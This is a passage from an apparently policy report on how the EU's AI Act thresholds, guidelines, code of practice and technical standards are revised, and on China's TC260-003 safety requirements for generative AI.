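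The Commission can use this power to achieve much of what a lower threshold would. If a company trained a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and it matched the hacking ability of models above the threshold, the Commission could designate that model without designating less capable ones trained with the same amount of computation. It could do so without an objection period for Parliament and the Council or a public comment period. The company could challenge the decision in court and could later ask the Commission to reassess the model.

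A provider above the threshold can likewise argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof about systemic risk therefore falls on the Commission for models below 10^25 and on the provider for models above it.

### Guidelines that contain numbers

On 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. According to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines are meant to give legal certainty to companies that build on AI models as well as those that train them. The guidelines contain several figures that are not in the Act.

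The Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to "significant generality" but gives no number. The Commission adopted an indicative line of 10^23 operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider whose model is above that line must, among other things, document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in the consultation draft, as a comparison in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows, so it raised the line tenfold in the final text. A tenfold change to the 10^25 threshold would be subject to two possible vetoes.

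A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the company may also take on the systemic-risk duties.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and a software company retrains it for banks with another 5 × 10^24. That is a sixth of the original, below the threshold of a third, so the software company has no duties as a provider. If the Commission changed "a third" to "a tenth", the threshold would fall from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 operations. The software company would then become the provider of a model with systemic risk and need its own safety framework.

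The software company may not know how much computation the original model took, because developers often keep the figure secret. If it can't estimate the amount, the guidelines substitute a third of the systemic-risk threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24. The company in this example would exceed that figure, so it could become a provider because its supplier wouldn't disclose a number. A delegated act that raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 would also raise the substitute figure tenfold, possibly without anyone considering companies that modify models.

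The guidelines also affect how the 10^25 threshold applies, because they explain how to count training operations. A model's main training run might take 8 × 10^24 operations, after another 3 × 10^24 were used to generate artificial training data. The model is in the stricter category only if both count, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The Act's preamble includes the generation of artificial data, so the Commission couldn't easily leave it out altogether. It has more freedom over harder cases, such as data that a company generates and then throws away, or computation that several models share.

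#### How the Commission can revise them

The Commission released draft guidelines for public consultation in April 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The training compute threshold then changed from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which suggests that the Commission was willing to change important points. But Article 96, the Act's general article on guidelines, doesn't require a public consultation, though the Commission must involve the AI Board and pay particular attention to small companies, local authorities and the sectors most affected.

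The same article, on the European Commission's *Article 96* page, provides for updates whenever the Commission considers them necessary. Member states and the AI Office can request an update, while companies and researchers can only suggest one. The Commission could therefore replace the one-third test after a discussion with the Board, and the software company might not learn of the change until the new text was published.

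The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, as Freshfields points out. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider that disagrees with the guidelines usually can't ask a court to annul them, because they aren't binding. It would have to ignore them, wait for the Commission to act against it and then argue that the Commission had misread the law. Most companies would rather comply, much as American companies do with guidance from their own regulators.

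The guidelines partly constrain the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it can't depart from them in an individual case without good reason. But the court let the Commission apply a new method for calculating fines that it had adopted after the cartel's conduct, because the companies should have foreseen that the method might change. The software company could therefore object if the Commission applied a one-tenth test to it while the guidelines still had a one-third test, but its objection would be much weaker if the Commission had revised the guidelines first.

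### Who wrote the code

The Act left the AI Office to organise the drafting of the code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society organisations and others. Member state representatives and international observers also followed the work, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page.

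The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025, after the 2 May deadline set by Article 56 of the Act. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk. The experts admitted that this draft still lacked the clarity they expected of a final version. The final code has three chapters and 12 commitments: one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. The number fell partly because the experts merged commitments, so the drop is little evidence of whether the code became weaker.

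A more important change was to the list of risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model would have to assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of further risks for providers to consider. That left four compulsory risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that a code should not narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed. In the final version, the experts kept the four compulsory risks but also required providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

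The protest raised a fair question about authority, because the Act counts large-scale effects on fundamental rights as systemic risks, and 13 experts had to decide which of those effects a company must always test for. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, goes further and argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk is so vague that it leaves key decisions about its content to private actors. The code reduces that problem by naming four risks, but a company that signs it still has a lot of say in which other risks are serious enough to count and how much risk it will accept.

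#### Unequal access

Participants did not all have the same opportunities to contribute. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings, where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for other people's.

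The Commission had announced this arrangement when the process began. It explained that the providers would be the ones carrying out the code, and it promised to share the workshop minutes with the other participants.

The Act itself provides for unequal treatment. It lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies may "support the process". *Recital 116* in the preamble, as published on the European Commission's website, adds that the AI Office "could" consult civil society where appropriate. So the Commission consulted far more people than the Act required, and the campaigners had no legal right to the access they wanted.

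The Commission's reason is convincing for questions about feasibility, because only a provider can explain how long a particular test takes or which security measure would slow down its researchers. It is much less convincing for deciding which risks belong on the compulsory list, since people who might suffer discrimination know at least as much about that as the companies do. Separate workshops on the two kinds of question would have addressed most of the complaint.

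Companies attacked the EU's digital rules as too burdensome, and some of those rules already looked likely to be revised, Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Meta then refused to sign the code, so industry's better access evidently didn't give every company the text it wanted.

### Why a voluntary code matters

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have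 until August 2027 to comply.

The fines are for breaking the Act, so breaking the code is not an offence in itself. But for companies that sign the code, the European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to concentrate on whether they follow it when checking compliance. In everyday supervision, the code therefore stands in for the Act's much vaguer duties. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine.

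A company that hasn't signed the code must show another way that it complies. The Commission expects an explanation, for example a *gap analysis* that compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta can therefore stay outside the code but will probably have to read it closely. If a revised code added a new cyber test, Meta would have to explain in its next gap analysis why it had not run that test or what it did instead.

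The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The AI Office began to use its new powers on 24 August, when it sent leading AI developers formal requests about their security practices (Wright, 2026, *AI Round-Up*). By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That is more companies than have signed the code, so several must not have signed it. Companies now have to explain their safety measures to an authority that can fine them, although the requests don't mean that any of them has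 broken the law. The code is the most convenient way to organise their answers.

### How the code can change

The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review would take place by July 2027. It may start a formal update earlier because of new technology, new risks or experience with the Act. The FAQ mentions a possible "streamlined process" for updates. The Act does not require the AI Office to bring back the 13 experts or the 1,000 participants.

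A new version of the code doesn't automatically bind the companies that signed the old one. The AI Office will send them the updated text and invite them to sign it, and a signatory can withdraw from the code at any time. A company that finds a new measure too expensive can therefore refuse to sign. No American arrangement described so far allows this. A toy maker that dislikes the 2023 edition of the toy standard, for example, can't keep following the 2017 one.

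The Commission can put pressure on a company that refuses to sign an updated version of the code. Signing helps a provider because the Commission and the AI Board have found the code adequate. The Commission must also keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives. If it decided in 2027 that only the updated version was adequate, having signed the old one would help the company much less. The company would then be in roughly the same position as Meta, which declined to sign the code. It could still argue that its measures met the Act, since the Act would not have changed.

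This gives the large developers more influence over a revision than a comment period would. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said privately that they would not sign a draft, the AI Office would have to either weaken it or publish a code without the companies it most needs to cover and then enforce the Act against them directly. The second option was hardly credible before August 2026, because the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. It is more credible now, which may make the next revision stricter than the first version.

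#### Changing what the code means

The AI Office can also influence how companies apply the code without revising it. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026 and discussed systemic risk, model safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

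The taskforce has no power to amend the text. But much of the code depends on phrases such as "state of the art" and "appropriate", and the companies and their regulator can develop a shared understanding of them in these meetings. If they agreed that a hacking test such as Cybench had become too easy to be state of the art, signatories would have good reason to drop it the next day. This is a sensible way to retire outdated tests, but the same group could also come to accept a lower level of care, and no one in the meetings has the job of objecting. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and its members, which helps outsiders find out who attends but not how the group came to interpret a particular phrase.

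Published analysis can also fill in the code's text. Commitment 8 requires a provider to decide who in the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that this management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how to interpret this commitment, using its wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and its recommendations include a detailed checklist.

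The checklist is not binding, and the report presents its subject as a research question rather than announcing a Commission position. But a compliance officer who expects questions from the AI Office would be unwise to ignore it, because the Commission's digital department published it. If the checklist is more demanding than the code, it will in effect raise the standard for cautious companies without their signing anything new. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by stating whether its inspectors will use the checklist.

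### The power that the Omnibus removed

Until July 2026 the Commission had the stronger option of approving a code by *implementing act*, which sets uniform conditions for applying a law. This would have given the code "general validity within the Union", in the words of the old Article 56 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission would have needed to submit a draft to a committee of member-state representatives, who could have blocked it by qualified majority. The Act never explained whether general validity would have bound companies that had not signed the code, though it would at least have made the code much harder to ignore.

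The Digital Omnibus deleted this power with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. Parliament and the Council reasoned that the codes have "limited legal effect" and, in particular, do not create a *presumption of conformity*, the legal assumption that whoever follows a document complies with the law. Harmonised European standards do create this presumption. They concluded that a vote on the code was not strictly necessary and that providers could rely on the code once the Commission had found it adequate.

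This is legally correct but understates how much the code matters in practice. The Commission organises its supervision around the code and expects even non-signatories to compare themselves with it. By removing the implementing act, the legislators made it impossible to impose the code on Meta by that route, but they also removed the only procedure in which governments would have voted on the code's content.

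The Omnibus also changed who assesses the code. Under the old text, the AI Office and the AI Board jointly assessed whether a code covered the providers' duties. Now the Commission does this alone, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If the Board thought a revised code too weak, the Commission would have to take that seriously but could still approve the code.

The Commission's one remaining implementing power, under *Article 56*, is to adopt common rules for providers if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would bind every provider, whether or not it had signed the code, and a committee of member states would vote on them. The Commission can't use this power now, because it and the Board have found the present code adequate. It could use it if the code were later found inadequate, for instance because too many of its methods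 were out of date. The 2025 date seems to apply only to a code that was late, though a provider might argue that it limits the whole power to the first code.

The fallback also gives the AI Office leverage in negotiations over an update. If the companies reject every reasonable draft, the Commission could declare the old code inadequate and write the rules itself, with the governments' votes. The public would probably get to comment, since the Commission usually invites feedback on draft implementing acts too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, used such an opportunity to submit its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), on enforcement against AI systems built with these models.

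### How a signatory changes its own framework

Under the code, each signatory with a systemic-risk model must write its own safety framework, as in California, and can revise it without asking permission. But the code's safety and security chapter sets more conditions on revisions than SB 53 does.

A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework, or its compliance with it, has been seriously undermined. It must keep the framework at or above the state of the art. Every update needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why, whereas California requires a justification only if the change is material. The signatory must give the AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

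Suppose a developer decides to stop having outside experts test its cyber safeguards. In California, it would have 30 days to publish the change and a reason. Under the code, it would have to send the new text to the AI Office within a week. The Office could argue that a framework without outside testing was below the state of the art, ask the developer to explain and, if the answer was poor, investigate whether the developer still met its duties under the Act. The developer could reply that the code allows exceptions to outside testing, for example when a developer can't find qualified evaluators.

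The public would learn less than in California. A signatory to the code has to publish only a summary of its framework and updates, with commercially sensitive information removed if it chooses, and only if publication is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. If a company weakened a safeguard such as outside testing, the regulator would be well placed to notice, but an outside researcher might see only a summary that had never mentioned it. This matters less for a developer like Anthropic, which uses one document for both laws, because European readers can look at the Californian copy.

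## European technical standards: committee documents with legal effect

A company that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. Following the code of practice doesn't give this presumption of conformity. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write the standard, and the presumption begins once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A company can use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets the Act.

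The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems, such as software for policing, choosing job applicants or running critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021.

### How EN 18286 got into the Official Journal

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers a provider's quality management system, the internal rules and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI.

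The European Commission examined an existing international standard on a similar subject, ISO/IEC 42001, and found that its purpose and idea of risk differed from the Act's. Broadly, the standard helps an organisation meet its own objectives, while the Act protects the people whom a system might harm. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new text.

| Date | Step | Who decides | Who else can speak |
|---|---|---|---|
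| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards | The Commission, with the approval of a committee of member states | Recognised stakeholder groups |
| Until October 2025 | A working group writes the draft | Experts named by national standards bodies | Recognised groups and Commission officials, without a vote |
| From 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry | National standards bodies vote on the draft | Anyone |
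| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | National standards bodies | Nobody |
| July to October 2026 | The Commission reviews the text | The Commission | Nobody has a right to |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation takes effect | The Commission | A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards |

The standard on quality management systems gained legal effect in October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026), nearly three years and five months after the Commission's request of May 2023 (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission replaced that request in 2025 because it had made it before the AI Act was law.

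The public enquiry is an ordinary citizen's one real opportunity to comment. It normally lasts 12 weeks, and people usually comment through their national standards body. The enquiry for EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so someone whose comment the committee rejects may never find out why.

A small firm can also ask its national body to nominate one of its staff as an expert, if it can spare the person for years of meetings. Otherwise it can rely on Small Business Standards, one of four organisations recognised and funded under EU law to represent groups with little presence in standards work. The others represent consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS) and trade unions (ETUC). The Commission consults all four before it requests a standard. Small Business Standards also chairs the working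 group on the quality management standard.

The Commission's review is a serious but limited check. Officials use a checklist to assess, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft AI standard and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it can't rewrite the technical content, much as FERC can only send a grid standard back to the industry's drafters.

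After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A small firm or civil-society group has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object.

#### Who starts a revision

The Official Journal cites only the 2026 edition of EN 18286. If JTC 21 publishes a new edition in 2028, following it will give companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited that edition too. By contrast, a revision to the American toy standard becomes law unless the regulator objects.

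CEN and CENELEC review their standards at least every five years. JTC 21 or a national body can propose an earlier revision, and the Commission can request one, so a researcher who finds a flaw in EN 18286 has to persuade one of them to act. Under a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation law, only representatives of the national bodies may vote to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard that the Commission requested.

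The two organisations' technical boards can also delay new proposals. In September 2025 they postponed all those unrelated to the Commission's request until the working groups had dealt with the comments on the requested standards, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

### The vote that CEN and CENELEC removed

The AI standards were due in August 2025, but by that April the standards bodies expected the work to run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). Slides published by the Council of the EU attribute the delay to the subject's technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

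National bodies normally vote on a draft during the public enquiry, then hold a *Formal Vote* on the text after the committee has revised it in response to comments. In mid-October 2025 the technical boards decided that an AI standard could skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

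CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the second vote is skipped, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing as soon as the current one is published.

Suppose a university group discovers during the enquiry that a company could easily cheat on a draft standard's test for biased hiring software. Under the normal procedure, the committee could fix the test, and if the committee didn't, national bodies could vote against the final text. Under the faster procedure, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the faulty test. A national body that agreed with the researchers would have to vote against the whole draft at the enquiry or accept the fault until the next edition.

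Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several of the key people involved. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see the six drafts, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. This reply is a good answer to the charge that they had shut people out, but a weaker one to the complaint that comments would arrive too late to matter.

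EN 18286 itself may not have skipped the Formal Vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it more than five months after a 12-week enquiry would have ended, which was long enough to revise the text and vote again.

### How late standards moved the law

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. They also cited late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

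| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By missing its deadline, JTC 21 helped give companies that sell hiring software another 16 months, although it had no power to change when the Act applied. Elected legislators granted this extension, whereas most of the changes to operative texts described so far were not made by elected legislators. But they would have found it hard to refuse, because the alternative was to enforce the duties before companies had a standard to follow.

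Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the dates in the table. A company with experts on JTC 21 would then have had a reason to work slowly, because finishing the standards early would have brought its own duties forward. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which removed that incentive.

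Some manufacturers still need the standards urgently. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own substitute for them, that cover all the technical requirements for such systems. EN 18286 isn't enough by itself because it gives a presumption of conformity only for the quality management duties in Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and leaves out matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity. Until the other standards are available, the manufacturer would have to pay an outside body to assess the product.

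The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. This adds work for standards bodies that are already behind schedule.

### No standards yet for general-purpose models

The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, but the Commission does not appear to have requested any. Its 2025 request and the new duty in the Omnibus both concern high-risk systems.

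A standardisation request would eventually change who controls the text that providers follow. Under the Act, providers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. JTC 21 would write that standard and national standards bodies would vote on it, so OpenAI or Google could no longer delay a revision by refusing to sign it, as they can with the code.

The obvious objection is that the process is slow. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in about June 2030. A hacking test that the committee chose in the first year would almost certainly be useless by then, so the standard would probably have to let companies choose the tests, as the code does.

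### Common specifications: the Commission's fallback

If the standards bodies fail to produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself. Companies that follow these get the same presumption of conformity as they would by following a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Article 41 of the AI Act sets the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of the following must be true:

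- no European standards body accepted the request;
- the standards bodies missed the deadline;
- the standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standards don't comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must not already cite a standard on the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies, academics and civil society, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft specifications. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications. A member state that thinks a specification is inadequate can ask the Commission to change it.

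The missed deadline of August 2025 seems to have met the second condition on the list. But CEN and CENELEC had promised the standards for late 2026, so the Commission would have struggled to argue that none would arrive within a reasonable period. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Following guidance does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

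The Commission can't use the fallback for general-purpose models because it hasn't requested standards for them. It would instead have to find the code of practice inadequate and adopt common rules under a different article.

Common specifications might satisfy some critics of private standards, since governments vote on them and the Commission usually publishes drafts for feedback. But *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), points to an unresolved dispute over copyright and warns that adopting them before the EU reforms its standards system could create fragmentation and uncertainty. The Commission would also need technical experts, and many of the leading ones already sit on JTC 21.

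### Who sits on JTC 21?

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of the committee's membership. In *Bias Baked In* (January 2025), the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. The rest included academics, public bodies and civil society.

The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. According to the results, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were "independents".

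Both counts could be accurate. They may cover different people, since the questionnaire concerned the working groups and could count only those who answered it. They may also classify consultants differently. In a group of 100 experts, for example, 45 might work for companies, 15 might be consultants and 40 might come from universities, public bodies and campaign groups. A watchdog that counts the consultants as corporate would find a business majority of 60, while a questionnaire in which they describe themselves as independent would show a non-business majority of 55.

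Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog group, wants consultants on the standards committee to disclose their clients, which would resolve much of the uncertainty about whom they work for. Even the Commission cannot currently check this. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, officials replied that they held neither.

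The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that the standards bodies' code of conduct includes transparency. The code also tells participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. This may help people speak freely, but a short public list of experts and their employers wouldn't reveal what anyone had said.

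CEN and CENELEC say JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation, and they point to the task group's workshops, surveys and newsletters. The Commission considers companies' central role reasonable because they will be the main users of the standards and have the necessary expertise. This reasoning is convincing for a standard on record-keeping but less so for one on bias, where somebody may have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted is acceptable. Engineers can measure that gap, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should tolerate.

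EU money narrows the difference in resources a little. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants and ETUC €366,000, but those sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. The Commission accepts that the cost of taking part and the length of the process still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

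### What the EU's court has and hasn't decided

Critics base much of their legal case on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had swelled under a youth centre in Dublin and cracked the building. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such stone, given that a private body had written it.

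The Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law. The Commission requests the standard and supervises the work, and citation in the Official Journal gives the standard legal effects. The judgment didn't make the standard compulsory, and it left the Irish courts to decide under their own law whether the supplier had broken its contract.

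The second case began when Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit from the American copyright litigation, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people need to be able to read the law. The court did not decide whether copyright protects the standards.

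Neither judgment gives anyone a right to join a drafting committee, vote on a standard or get an answer to a comment. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that such rights follow from the first ruling, because if standards are part of EU law, those who write them should meet the EU's principles of openness and accountability. The Commission replies that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the rulings therefore don't cover drafts, agendas or minutes.

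The Commission has the better reading of the second case, which concerned finished standards. But its position has the awkward result that citizens have had a strong claim to a copy of EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, yet under the same ruling had no such claim to the committee's papers while it was still possible to influence the text.

*James Elliott* helps critics more on the question of supervision. The court relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies, and the Commission now accepts that it is responsible for that monitoring. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21. Monitoring that ignored who was writing the text would be hard to call detailed, although the judgment doesn't say that the Commission must find out.

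### The Ombudsman's decision and proposals for reform

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more transparent, and made non-binding suggestions for doing so.

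Consumer groups disagree about how much to change. ANEC wants to strengthen the existing system. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it accepts that standards should arrive on time but opposes weakening inclusiveness to achieve this, and it wants a permanent multidisciplinary team in the Commission to assess standards. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) goes further and would bar the EU from using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. JTC 21 could then still specify how to measure a gap in hiring rates, but legislators would have to set the limit on that gap. This would keep the most political decision out of the committee but make the limit much slower to change.

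KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, supports free participation, freely available documents and stronger voting rights for groups that represent society (KAN, 2025). Voting rights would make the biggest difference, because a group that can only comment depends on a national body to take up its point. They would also change the present system, in which national bodies are supposed to reconcile the competing interests in their own country before they vote.

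Any of these changes would need an amendment to the EU's standardisation law. The Commission intended to propose a revision by the end of September 2026 as part of a wider European Product Act, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. CEN and CENELEC could start publishing the names of their experts' employers without waiting for the revision.

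## China and South Korea: technical committees and ministerial decrees

China's main safety requirements for chatbots and image generators began in 2024 as a technical document from a standards committee and became a national standard the next year. Both versions are formally voluntary, but a company can hardly launch a public AI service in China without following them. South Korea put its safety duties in a statute but left the threshold that triggers them to a presidential decree and most of the detail to one ministry.

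### How a voluntary document came to decide who can launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most popular chatbots. The Measures don't specify what a model must do to pass the assessment.

TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, filled this gap. On 29 February 2024 it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document numbered TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

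The document requires providers to assess themselves against each of its provisions when they file, and to submit a report signed by senior managers, including the company's legal representative. Officials can also use the document as a reference for judging how safe a service is. A provider may report that it doesn't conform to a provision and show that another measure works equally well, much as companies outside the EU's code of practice can. But officials decide whether to accept that explanation, and the company can't launch the service until they do.

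An American court might find that guidance used this way was binding in practice and should have gone through notice and comment. If officials refuse to approve a Chinese company's model, the company can ask for an administrative review, but it will need the same officials' approval for its next model.

Officials may not apply every provision strictly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions in a note to its translation of the 2025 standard how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

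### The question bank and the pass mark

TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The provider builds its own bank of test questions, which should contain at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. The provider should update the bank every month. It tests the model on at least 1,000 questions chosen at random from the bank. For the model to pass, at least 90 per cent of its answers must be free of every listed risk.

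Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. In samples of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

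Under this arrangement, a company can add questions about a new trick the day it learns of it, while the 90 per cent pass mark stays the same until the committee revises it. The weakness is that the company also decides how hard the questions are. Suppose it finds 100 prompts that always make its model promote terrorism. It could leave them out of the question bank. If it added them to a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 48 of them, so the model could fail every one and still pass if it did well on the rest.

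Most of the document is about controlling content. One paragraph is closer in subject to American and European frontier AI laws. Under it, providers should be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and should watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The paragraph sets no test or threshold for any of these risks.

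### From technical document to national standard

In October 2023, TC260 published a draft of the technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), and took comments for two weeks. It finished the document less than five months after publishing the draft.

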